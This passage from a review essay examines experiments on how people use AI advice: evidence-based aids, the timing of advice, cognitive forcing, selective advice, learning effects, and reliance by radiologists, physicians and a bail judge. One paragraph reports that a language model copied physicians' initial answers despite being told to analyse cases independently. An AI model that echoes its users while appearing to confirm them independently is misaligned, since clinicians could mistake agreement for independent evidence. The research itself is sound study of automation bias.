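The skin study differs from the house-price experiment in several ways that could affect the result. Each person used both aids, so people could compare them directly, but what they learned from one might also have affected how they used the other. Examining all the evidence took more work because there were seven possible answers instead of three, and EvaSkan users have to select each diagnosis in turn. People also had to judge whether the AI had identified a feature correctly, not just whether the feature mattered, so similar times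 for the two aids on house prices don't imply similar times on images. Like the house-price experiment, the skin study compared the aids only with each other, so it can't show whether either is better than no help.

### Judging incomes

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, tested the idea on 375 people in Germany, including a group without help. Participants saw 20 facts about each of four people, such as age, health and whether the person had a degree, and estimated the probability that each earned more than the median income. Kornowicz drew each participant's four people from a pool of 20. The AI, a simple statistical model, was right about 15 of those 20. Participants earned £3 plus up to £6 for accuracy.

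He calculated how much each fact raised or lowered the AI's probability, and presented the results as bar charts with a written description. One group saw this evidence straight away. Another, which he calls the Evaluative AI group, had to click one button to see the evidence in favour and another to see the evidence against. Only this group had the control Miller wants people to have.

| What people saw | Brier score | Seconds per case |
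|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.200 | 41 |
| AI's probability | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| AI's probability and the evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence for and against, behind buttons | 0.230 | 52 |

The AI alone scored 0.178, and someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25. People's scores and reported mental effort showed no statistically significant differences between groups. All three groups with evidence were significantly slower than both the people who saw only the AI's probability and the people without help.

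Evaluative AI may have done worse than "no significant difference" implies. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations puts the group given the buttons 0.057 behind the group shown only the probability, with a margin of error of about 0.036. However, those two groups were the furthest apart, and Kornowicz's own test, which compared all five groups, gave a p-value of 0.15. These results don't establish that evaluative AI does harm, but nothing in them suggests that a larger study would have found a benefit.

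Kornowicz concludes that people engaged only superficially with the evidence. Of the 91 people with buttons, 57 (63%) opened both sides for every case, almost the same share as opened every document in the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues. But people usually opened the two sides within a few seconds of each other, as if by routine. Someone testing a hypothesis would more likely consider the evidence on one side before opening the other.

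Kornowicz also asked people to describe how they had decided. Without help, 92% mentioned at least one fact about the people they were judging, compared with 55% of those who had the buttons and 66% of those who saw only the AI's probability. He suggests that people left some of the thinking to the AI, but people with an AI may also have had something else to write about. If Miller is right, people who explore the evidence themselves should think about the case more than people who are just given an answer, and these descriptions don't show that.

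### Why the results might differ

The AI's error rate is probably the most important difference. In the house-price experiment, replacing the recommendation with evidence on every option reduced agreement with the AI's right answers by about 7 points and with its wrong answers by about 21. Suppose people found the right answer in half of the cases where the evidence kept them from accepting a wrong one. If they behaved the same way with a better AI, the evidence would improve accuracy only while the AI was right less than about 61% of the time. Even if they found the right answer in all of those cases, the limit would be about 76%. Kornowicz's AI was right 75% of the time, so the house-price results imply little or no gain in accuracy in his experiment.

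Older experiments that Kornowicz reviews give this explanation some support. Lai and Tan used an AI that was right 87% of the time, and people did best when they saw both its recommendation and highlighted text. Carton and colleagues used an AI that was less accurate than people, and neither explanations nor recommendations helped. But a later experiment by Lai's group found that adding a recommendation to an explanation didn't help further, so accuracy can't be the only factor.

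The recommendations also took different forms. In the house-price experiment, the AI gave a price range without indicating how certain the prediction was, so only people who could compare the evidence for all three ranges could see the uncertainty. In the income experiment, the recommendation was itself a probability, and a set of bars could hardly have shown the uncertainty more clearly. People also had to answer with a probability, and anyone who copied the AI's would have scored about 0.178, better than four of the five groups.

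Kornowicz's question also gave people only two hypotheses to compare. With three price ranges, a person might use the evidence to rule one out and then choose between the other two. But when the question is only whether an income is above the median, evidence for one answer is also evidence against the other. Seeing both sides can still show a person that the case is close, but there is no third answer they might have overlooked.

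The evidence also took more effort to use. Kornowicz's participants had 20 facts to consider, compared with six for the houses, and the Evaluative AI group had to click to see the AI's evidence. Kornowicz hid it because Le and colleagues had shown the evidence for the "low" price range by default, which might have influenced people's answers. This made his test fairer but gave participants another reason not to look at the evidence. They also judged only four cases and learned the right answers only at the end, whereas the house-price participants had three practice examples before judging 12 houses. Someone new to such a display may need more than four cases to learn how much weight to give a long bar.

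The small number of cases also made individual scores less reliable, with standard deviations up to about twice as large as in the house-price experiment. Kornowicz had planned the sample to detect a medium-sized effect. He could easily have missed an advantage as small as the one Le and colleagues found.

An experiment could separate these explanations by using one task with several possible answers and varying how often the AI is wrong and whether its recommendation includes a probability. If evidence for and against each option still did better than a calibrated probability from a fairly accurate AI, Miller's argument about hypothesis testing would have much stronger support. If it helped only when the AI was often wrong, its main benefit would be keeping people from following bad advice. The fact-checking experiments in which a language model argued for both answers favour the second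 possibility, since seeing both sides mainly made people follow the AI less.

Neither the house-price nor the income experiment tested the people Miller had in mind, experts who are accountable for the result. Kornowicz tried to imitate rare, important decisions by offering a fairly large bonus on a few cases, but his participants were lay people and earned an average bonus of £1.79. A specialist might make better use of the evidence because she can recognise when the AI has misinterpreted a finding. But she might also need it less if she would have looked for the same findings anyway.

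## Does the timing of advice change how well people decide and learn?

Timing affects how often people follow an AI more than it affects how accurate their decisions are. People who answer before seeing the AI's recommendation accept fewer of its mistakes, but usually less of its good advice too. An aid that gave advice only when the advice was likely to improve a person's answer did slightly better than one that always gave it. In a series of nutrition experiments, people learned from an AI's explanations only when it made no recommendation.

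### Anchoring on the AI or on oneself

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one considers. People may stick too closely to the AI's answer if they see it first, or to their own if they decide before seeing the AI's. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) found signs of both in 19 veterinary radiologists. Each read 40 X-rays of dogs and said which of 33 possible findings were present. An AI gave its confidence in each finding and put a red flag on those it rated at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight recorded their own diagnosis first and could revise it after seeing the output.

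The clearest evidence comes from findings close to the 60% cut-off. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 20% of the findings it rated at 55% to 59% and 48% of those it rated at 60% to 65%. X-rays with such similar ratings are unlikely to have differed much, so the flag probably caused most of the increase. Among radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's output, the increase was smaller, from 25% to 40%.

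But these radiologists revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, and only about 5% of those that disagreed with the AI. This probably lowered their accuracy. Judged against the majority view of an expert panel, the AI was right on 94% of findings and the radiologists on 90%. Since a finding is either present or absent, these figures imply that the AI was right in about two thirds of the remaining disagreements.

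Seeing the AI's answer first made radiologists more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On findings that experts tend to agree about, radiologists who saw the AI's answer first were right 96% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 94% for those who answered first. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 62% and 66%. Overall accuracy (91% and 90%) and time taken were almost the same. With so few radiologists, these small differences could be chance. If the pattern holds elsewhere, experiments that ask people to answer first understate how often people would follow a product that shows its answer immediately.

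### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three designs meant to make people think before they use advice. They call these cognitive forcing functions, an idea from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs have the same purpose. In the study, 199 crowd workers looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them with estimates of the carbohydrate saved and the similarity in flavour. In a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else.

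One forcing design made people answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button. Two comparison designs showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of these also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure.

| | No AI | Immediate advice | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
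| Picked the right ingredient where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made the best swap, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Made the best swap where the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Forcing helped people recover when the AI was wrong about a meal, but they still did much worse on those meals than people without the AI. Overall accuracy was about the same as with immediate advice. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from each other.

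Forcing probably helped people tell good advice from bad on this task, rather than only making them follow less of it. The table allows a rough test. Suppose forcing had simply made people ignore the AI on a random share of meals and answer as they would have alone. To raise their accuracy from 8% to 27% where the AI was wrong, they would have had to ignore it on about 46% of meals. Their overall accuracy in picking the ingredient would then have fallen from 56% to about 50%, because people alone were right only 42% of the time. With forcing, it was actually 57%. But people also seem to have lost about five points where the AI was right, which offset most of the gain where it was wrong.

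Buçinca and colleagues also report a trade-off between catching errors and liking the system. The forcing designs had a fairly small direct effect on ratings. On five-point scales, people rated them as more complex (2.95 against 2.64), but the differences in trust (3.72 against 3.91) and in willingness to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78) were not significant. The evidence for the trade-off is mostly a correlation. When the AI was wrong, people did better with systems they trusted and liked less, which may only mean that people who distrust an AI check it more carefully.

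They then split participants by how much they enjoy effortful thinking (their "need for cognition"). Where the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of best swaps from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy it and from 3% to 6% among the rest. Only the first gain was statistically significant, and they concluded that forcing could widen the gap between the two groups. The evidence for a wider gap is weak, because the two gains differ by six points with a margin of error of roughly eight, and the gains in picking the right ingredient were similar (21 and 17 points). The groups differed more clearly in their attitudes. People who enjoy effortful thinking trusted and liked the forcing designs less than immediate advice, while the others rated them about equally.

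### Later tests of forcing

Later results are less encouraging. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), people read a conversation and a document and then wrote a reply. Those who had to write their own version before seeing the AI's used less of its text, but this did not reduce the harm from its hallucinations (false statements). Writing first seems to have made people accept less of the AI's text without making them better at telling good text from bad.

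*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. In another test it cites, a milder design showed people only part of the AI's solution. They relied on wrong answers less than people given no explanation, but showing the complete solution worked even better.

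The results may differ because extra thought helps only when the available information can reveal the AI's mistake. In the meal experiment, people who looked carefully at the photograph could see that the AI had missed the rice, but thinking longer about a patient's file cannot establish whether the patient will become violent. This is a guess, since the experiments also differed in other ways, but it fits the broader finding that people benefit most from checking when they can verify the answer.

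### Advice under time pressure

Answering first takes time, which some decision-makers don't have. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), crowd workers prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by applying logical rules to the aliens' symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. A second-best medicine earned half marks, so the AI alone would have scored 70%. The AI also named an easily checked intermediate symptom that led to its recommendation.

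In the larger of two experiments, 316 people each worked for 20 minutes, some of them with countdown timers on the screen:

| | Score | Seconds per alien | Accepted wrong or second-best advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timers, no AI | 66% | 86 | – |
| No timers, AI first | 77% | 76 | 41% |
| No timers, own answer first | 79% | 79 | 36% |
| Timers, no AI | 51% | 44 | – |
| Timers, AI first | 74% | 41 | 59% |
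| Timers, own answer first | 76% | 55 | 44% |

Without timers, the timing of the advice made no significant difference. With timers, people who saw the AI's advice first accepted more of its bad advice, but they were 14 seconds faster per alien and scored about the same. At these speeds, someone who saw the advice first would score the equivalent of about 22 correct prescriptions in 20 minutes, compared with about 17 for someone who answered first. Showing the advice first may therefore be better for a clinic with a long queue, despite the overreliance, but it may not be better where a single wrong prescription could be fatal.

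People who accepted a lot of bad advice in the first half of the session also tended to do so in the second half. In an exploratory analysis of people who got a mixture of timings under time pressure, these overreliers scored 55% on hard puzzles when they saw the AI's advice before answering and 70% when they answered first. The others did about equally well either way and were faster when they saw the advice first. Swaroop and colleagues suggest adapting the timing to the user. The subgroups were small, so this needs a separate test. A system could also identify overreliers only by giving users some cases with known answers.

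### Advice only when it is likely to help

In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) tested a different approach, in which everyone answers first but sees the AI's advice only in some cases. Their 1,096 crowd workers each estimated how likely 50 defendants were to break the terms of their pretrial release. An algorithm trained on 47,141 past cases also made an estimate for each defendant. A second model then used the defendant's details, the algorithm's estimate and the worker's first answer to determine whether to show the worker that estimate.

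The researchers trained this second model on 6,250 predictions from an earlier experiment, each labeled by whether the algorithm or the person had been closer to the actual outcome. In the new experiment, the model's choices about whether to show the advice were correct 74% of the time. Never showing the advice would have been correct about 62% of the time, because people's first answers were often at least as good as the algorithm's.

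| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Score | Adopted the estimate exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – |
| Always | 0.770 | 31% |
| In randomly chosen cases | 0.755 | 68% |
| When the second model expected it to help | 0.781 | 74% |
| Only when it was closer to the known outcome | 0.825 | 72% |

(The score is one minus the squared error, so higher is better. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80. No real system could use the last rule, which depends on knowing the outcome in advance.)

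People responded more strongly to advice when they saw it less often, which Noti and Chen call a scarcity effect. Scarcity alone didn't improve decisions, however. People who saw advice in randomly chosen cases adopted the estimate more than twice as often as people who always saw it, but they scored lower, so the benefit of selective advice came from picking the right cases. Swaroop and colleagues found a similar scarcity effect in their puzzles, but only without time pressure.

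The advantage of selective over constant advice is statistically clear, but it is only 0.011, about a fifth of the gain from constant advice over none. The task also left little room for skill. Between 30% and 33% of the defendants broke their terms, so someone who ignored the profiles and always answered 30% would have scored about 0.78 or 0.79, matching the group with selective advice. Noti and Chen also report a score based on the plain error, on which this group got 0.62 and the algorithm got 0.60. But that score rewards extreme answers, and someone who always answered 0% would have got at least 0.67.

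### What people learn from an aid

A person who uses an aid every day may learn from it, which could matter more in the long run than a small gain on each case. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, measured learning by asking people which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat. People answered three different questions about each fact, first without help, then with it, then without it again. The third answer showed whether they had learned anything.

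Each of three experiments (221 to 268 participants) used a different form of AI help. Everyone also answered some questions without the AI and found out afterwards whether they were right, with or without an explanation.

| Help from the AI | Gain while it helped | Learning from the AI | Learning from plain feedback | Learning from explained feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
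| Own answer, then both | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation alone | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

A gain of 0.34 means roughly that people closed a third of the gap between their first score and a perfect one. All three kinds of help improved answers at the time, but people learned more than they did from plain feedback only when the AI gave an explanation without a recommendation. They learned about as much from that as from explained feedback. A replication with new participants supported this.

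This is probably because someone who reads "choose the left meal, because avocados are a significant source of fat" can skip the explanation. Without the recommendation, they have to find the avocado and apply the fact themselves. Since the explanation was a plain fact about food, showing it alone comes close to evidence-only assistance.

More surprisingly, people who answered first learned nothing extra, even though answering first is supposed to make them think. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that it may make people reflect on what they already know but not combine it with what the AI tells them. This would also explain why the radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' study so rarely revised a diagnosis.

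Three features of the design limit the result. The AI was always right, so the experiments don't show what people would learn from false explanations. Each experiment tested a different kind of help, with mostly volunteers in the first and mostly paid workers in the third, although the replication used volunteers and found the same pattern. A typical session lasted about six minutes, so people may have forgotten the facts by the next day. People with a high need for cognition learned more from explanations alone than others (0.39 against 0.26).

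All the explanations told people what distinguished the right meal from the other one. With only two meals, there was only one wrong answer to argue against. With many options, the AI would have to predict which wrong answer the person was likely to give. For example, a doctor who tends to mistake one rash for another would learn more from an explanation of how the two differ than from a list of the right diagnosis's features. Buçinca and colleagues have since applied this idea to AI advice and reached the conclusion stated in their paper's title, *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*.

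### Helping today or teaching for later

The information that helps a person most today may not be the information that teaches them most. Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, show why with a mathematical model. In their example, a doctor predicts a patient's risk from up to three tests, and an algorithm chooses which results the doctor sees. Each test has a true weight, which is how much its result should change the prediction. The doctor has her own idea of each weight, which may be wrong:

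| | True weight | Doctor's weight | Error if hidden | Error if shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Test 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Test 3 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |

Hiding a test adds the square of its true weight to the doctor's average squared error, because she misses the information. Showing it adds the square of the gap between the doctor's weight and the true one, because she misreads it. Showing a test therefore helps only if her weight lies between zero and twice the true one. Test 1 is the most informative, but she overrates it so much that seeing it increases her error. For a single patient, the algorithm should show only tests 2 and 3, which gives a total error of 0.0925, compared with 0.2525 if it showed all three.

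Now suppose the doctor learns a test's true weight after using it once. If she sees all three tests, her error is 0.2525 for the first patient and zero after that. If she sees only tests 2 and 3, it is 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for every later one, because she never learns test 1's weight. Hiding test 1 still gives a lower total error over two patients (0.1825 against 0.2525), but a higher one over three (0.2725 against 0.2525).

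Noti and colleagues prove that some fixed set of tests is always among the best choices, so the algorithm never needs to vary its selection over time. The set becomes more informative as the person learns faster or as the designer gives more weight to future cases. In an emergency, for example, it may be right to show a doctor only tests she already understands.

The model assumes that people who keep using a piece of information eventually learn its true weight. Learning this normally requires finding out what happened to their patients, but most experiments on AI advice never show people the right answers. The conflict between helping and teaching also disappears when information is both useful and easy to interpret. That may be why explanations without recommendations both helped and taught people in the nutrition experiments, where the explanations, such as a sentence about avocados,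 were easy for anyone to understand.

### Habits that outlast the advice

People can also pick up an AI's weaknesses. The algorithm in Noti and Chen's experiment never gave a defendant a risk of zero. People who never saw its advice gave zero as their first answer 10.5% of the time, and were more accurate in those cases than on average. People who saw the algorithm's estimate for every case almost stopped answering zero, even though they saw each estimate only after giving their first answer. People who received selective advice still answered zero 11% of the time. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) cites experimental work in which people likewise reproduced an AI's biases in later judgements they made without it.

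Selective advice also seemed to help people learn, but mostly to match the algorithm, whose estimates were the only feedback they got. Over the 50 cases, their first answers became more likely to be at least as accurate as the algorithm's, but their accuracy against the real outcomes improved only weakly.

None of these studies establishes whether long use of an aid erodes skill. The aid stopped helping Google DeepMind's practised fact-checkers, but they may have been more able from the start. Noti and Chen's participants still expected advice when they gave their first answers, and Gajos and Mamykina tested people within minutes of helping them. To measure a loss of skill, researchers would need to test people working alone before they get the aid and again weeks after they lose it, and compare them with a group that had practised for just as long without one.

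## Do the findings hold for doctors, judges and other professionals?

Some of the findings hold for professionals. Doctors, like crowd workers, often accept an AI's mistakes, and neither long experience nor explanations reliably prevent this. But professionals can give good advice too little weight, as the 227 radiologists did. In a Wisconsin court, showing a judge a risk score changed some decisions without making them measurably more accurate. Most of the medical trials used written cases, so they are weaker evidence of how doctors use an aid with real patients.

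### What crowd-worker experiments leave out

A crowd worker usually knows little about the case that the AI doesn't, and has only a small bonus to lose. A doctor has years of training and can examine the patient, and a judge can hear from the defendant's lawyer. Studies that replace crowd workers with doctors include this expertise, but if the doctors and the AI read the same written case, the doctors don't have the extra information they could get by examining the patient.

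Responsibility could make professionals rely on an AI more or less. A doctor who is accountable for the result may check the AI more carefully, or may follow it because overruling it would be hard to defend if things went wrong. A judge may face criticism for releasing someone who then commits a violent crime, but rarely for demanding bail from someone who would have caused no trouble. Professionals also often work under time pressure, which the trauma experiment simulated but most experiments don't.

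In several experiments the AI was wrong half the time, which can make an aid look more harmful than it would be at its real error rate. But people who rarely see an error may stop looking for them, so an experiment with many errors could also overstate how well doctors would catch a rare one.

### Does experience protect against wrong advice?

Experience helps professionals resist wrong AI suggestions, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for breast images. They saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to make the system look credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

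| Radiologists' experience | Right where the suggestion was right | Right where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| A great deal | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists resisted it about twice as often as the others, but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. The gap between the columns may partly reflect the benefit of right suggestions, so it may overstate the harm from wrong ones. The first ten suggestions were all right, which may also have made the radiologists more trusting than they would be with a real product.

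Explanations did not solve the problem either. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states nine written cases of acute respiratory failure. The clinicians had to decide whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They saw predictions from a standard AI model for some cases and from a deliberately biased one for others, and 226 of them, chosen at random, also saw image-based explanations.

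Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians were 4.4 percentage points more accurate than their baseline with the standard model and its explanations. They were 11.3 points less accurate with the biased model, and explanations did not significantly reduce that drop. On these figures, the AI would lower clinicians' overall accuracy if it behaved like the biased model for more than about 28% of patients.

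The explanations did show what was wrong with the biased model. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of patients over 80, for whom the explanations highlighted the model's use of low bone density, which is irrelevant to the diagnosis. Clinicians may not have understood the highlighting, but even those who did would have had to work out the diagnosis themselves, as Fok and Weld's account predicts.

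### Language models and the order of opinions

The clinicians in that study saw predictions from a fixed list of three conditions. Doctors now often consult language models, which can discuss almost any case. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) reports that 66% of American physicians use them.

An early trial found little benefit from giving physicians a language model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians written cases. Those with the model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only conventional resources, such as reference works. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

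*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) used the same cases and scoring to test a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate with physicians. The model gave its own analysis, compared it with the physician's and commented on both. The 70 participants were US physicians, almost all in internal medicine. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other group answered first, pasted the case and their answers into the chat, and could then revise their answers.

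| Comparison | Difference in score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI first (85%) against no AI (75%) | 9.9 points | 4.7 to 15 |
| Own answer first (82%) against no AI (75%) | 6.8 points | 4.0 to 9.6 |
| AI first against own answer first | 3.0 points | −1.7 to 7.6 |
| The same, for final diagnosis and next steps only | 8.9 points | 1.1 to 16 |

The trial had no separate group without the AI. The 75% is what physicians in the second group scored before they saw its analysis, so some of their 6.8-point gain could come from looking at the case again.

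Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over the earlier trial to the collaborative design. They may be right, but they also showed everyone how to paste the whole case into the chat. Physicians in the earlier trial may have got less from the model because they gave it less information. That would also fit Everett and colleagues' own account of the problem, which is poor prompting. A trial that gave an ordinary chatbot the whole case would distinguish between the two explanations.

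Answering first is meant to protect people from an AI's mistakes, but here it didn't improve accuracy, and it seems to have reduced it on the final diagnosis and next steps. The physicians who saw the AI's answer first didn't necessarily judge it better. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's department of biomedical informatics, describes research in which physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view, particularly when the AI also gave an explanation. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI alone scored 87% on average, so greater deference would usually have helped.

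The abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, apparently because it uses the median. Neither group of physicians scored higher than the AI. In their meta-analysis, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise found that clinicians with AI did not consistently outperform AI alone.

Having physicians answer first also let the language model read their answers, and it seems to have copied them. This can't happen when the advice is fixed in advance. Everett and colleagues compared 58 of the AI's analyses with physicians' initial answers to the same cases. The AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received those answers, and 3% of the time when it hadn't. The researchers had told the model to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's view, but the instruction evidently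 didn't work. A physician could therefore mistake a partly copied answer for independent confirmation. The obvious remedy is to have the model finish its analysis before it receives the physician's answers.

### Planted errors and a traffic light

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI's errors arose naturally. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in which the researchers planted serious errors in the AI's recommendations. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half of the physicians got recommendations without planted errors, and the other half got recommendations with planted errors in three of the six cases.

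Physicians given the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9%, and those given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, physicians lost about 28 points on those cases. No group worked without the AI, so this loss again includes the benefit the other group got from good advice. Still, training and the freedom to ignore the AI weren't enough to protect physicians from the errors. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that about 70% of participants consulted the recommendations.

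*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a later trial that tested a warning. The trial again used AI-trained physicians and six written cases, three of them with planted errors, but this time everyone got the errors. One group saw only the recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a red, yellow or green light. The rating was the average from three language models of different families.

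Qazi and colleagues report that the 72 physicians did 7.6 points better with the warnings (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is one of the better results for showing confidence, perhaps because the rating came from models other than the one that gave the advice. But physicians saw the benchmark figure and the case ratings together, so the trial can't show which helped. The published summary also doesn't report the gain separately for correct and incorrect advice. Because half of the cases contained errors, a warning that made physicians more suspicious of all the advice might have helped too.

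A planted error may also be unusually easy for another model to spot. Shi and colleagues found that two models' natural mistakes overlapped more with each other than with people's. Three models could therefore give a green light to a natural mistake they all share, which would give a physician more reason to accept it than if there were no warning system.

### Published sources as clinical evidence

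An aid can also offer doctors medical literature to check its answer against. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with CORA, a language model that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. Forty-six physicians in dermatology from 21 countries each answered 16 written questions, first on their own. They then saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answer.

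Their accuracy rose from 70.8% (95% interval 67.0 to 74.5) to 82.6% (80.0 to 85.2). They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. How they used CORA depended heavily on what they thought of its sources:

| Physician's first answer and CORA's answer | No source judged supportive | At least one judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 34% (17 of 50) | 77% (93 of 121) |
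| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept their own answer | 92% (23 of 25) | 35% (8 of 23) |

Physicians usually followed a wrong answer that seemed supported, but almost never one that seemed unsupported. Chanda and colleagues call this a safety risk. However, nobody saw CORA's answers without sources, so the experiment can't show that the sources caused the difference. Physicians who already found an answer convincing may have been more willing to see support for it in a source, even though they were told to judge the two separately.

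The published counts can also be split by whether CORA was right, which is the most important split for comparison with crowd workers. When CORA was right, in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), physicians' accuracy rose from 73% to 90%. When it was wrong, in the other 92, their accuracy fell from 52% to 34%. This pattern is familiar from laboratory studies, and here it appeared among professionals who had sources on the screen.

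On the same counts, physicians would have done better by following CORA every time. When exactly one of the two was right at first, it was CORA in 171 of 219 cases. Even among those where the physician saw no support in the sources, CORA was right in 50 cases and the physician in 25. So the physicians' willingness to change a right answer came mostly from a sensible habit of deferring to CORA, although a hospital might still object if the resulting errors were dangerous.

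This tension increases with better models. CORA ran on Llama 4 Scout in the experiment, but Chanda and colleagues report that with GPT-5 it correctly answered 93.0% of a larger set of questions from the same collection. If physicians responded to right and wrong answers as they did in the experiment, they would be right about 86% of the time with such a model, which would leave them further behind it than they were behind CORA in the experiment.

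CORA cites sources for its own answer, whereas Miller proposes giving evidence for and against each option. A physician who abandoned a right answer because one paper seemed to support a wrong one might have kept it if the aid had also shown an opposing paper. But the fact-checking experiments suggest that seeing both sides can also make people reject good advice. Testing this would require giving one group sources for CORA's answer and another group sources on each alternative, with the same questions and model.

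### A risk score in a Wisconsin court

The best evidence from live decisions concerns bail. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin. At the first hearing, the judge either releases the arrested person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or requires cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment, a simple scoring system based on age and criminal history, estimates the risk of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns these scores into a recommendation.

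The judge received the assessment in 948 cases, chosen at random, and decided the other 943 without it. The people arrested didn't know whether the judge had seen the assessment, so it could affect their behaviour only through the judge's decision.

These decisions are hard to evaluate because, when the judge requires cash bail, nobody can see what the person would have done on a signature bond. The random assignment still makes it possible to compare the number of mistakes with and without the score. Suppose the judge grants 750 signature bonds in 1,000 cases without the score, and 600 of those people stay out of trouble while 150 offend. In 1,000 cases with the score, the judge again grants 750, but 620 stay out of trouble and 130 offend. Because the groups are random, each should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. If 20 more of them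 get signature bonds in the second group, 20 fewer face needless cash bail. The judge also releases 20 fewer people who offend. The score has therefore prevented 40 mistakes per 1,000 cases, even though the total number of mistakes in each group is unknown.

The real figures were less encouraging. The assessment did influence the judge, as these shares, calculated from the published counts, show:

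| How often the judge required cash bail | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Where the score recommended cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Where it recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| In all cases | 25% | 26% |

The judge became harsher on people with high scores and more lenient on people with low ones. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the share of wrong decisions for any of the three outcomes, and their estimates were fairly precise. If the score had been better than the judge at identifying risky cases, the judge's shift toward it should have reduced mistakes.

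The researchers also compared the judge's decisions with those the score alone would have produced, although no court had let the score decide alone. The outcome is unknown where the score would have released someone the judge did not, so they calculated the result under the most and least favourable assumptions. Under both, following the score alone would have led to needless cash bail clearly more often than the judge's decisions did. The score recommended cash bail in about 36% of all cases. Llama 3, a language model, was also harsher than the judge when the researchers gave it the same facts.

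Which is better depends on how one weighs the two kinds of mistake. For new violent crime, Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that the judge alone is preferable if needlessly demanding cash bail is at least 35% as bad as releasing someone who goes on to offend. For missed court dates, a needless demand would have to be at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who doesn't return. Below those levels, the data don't favour either.

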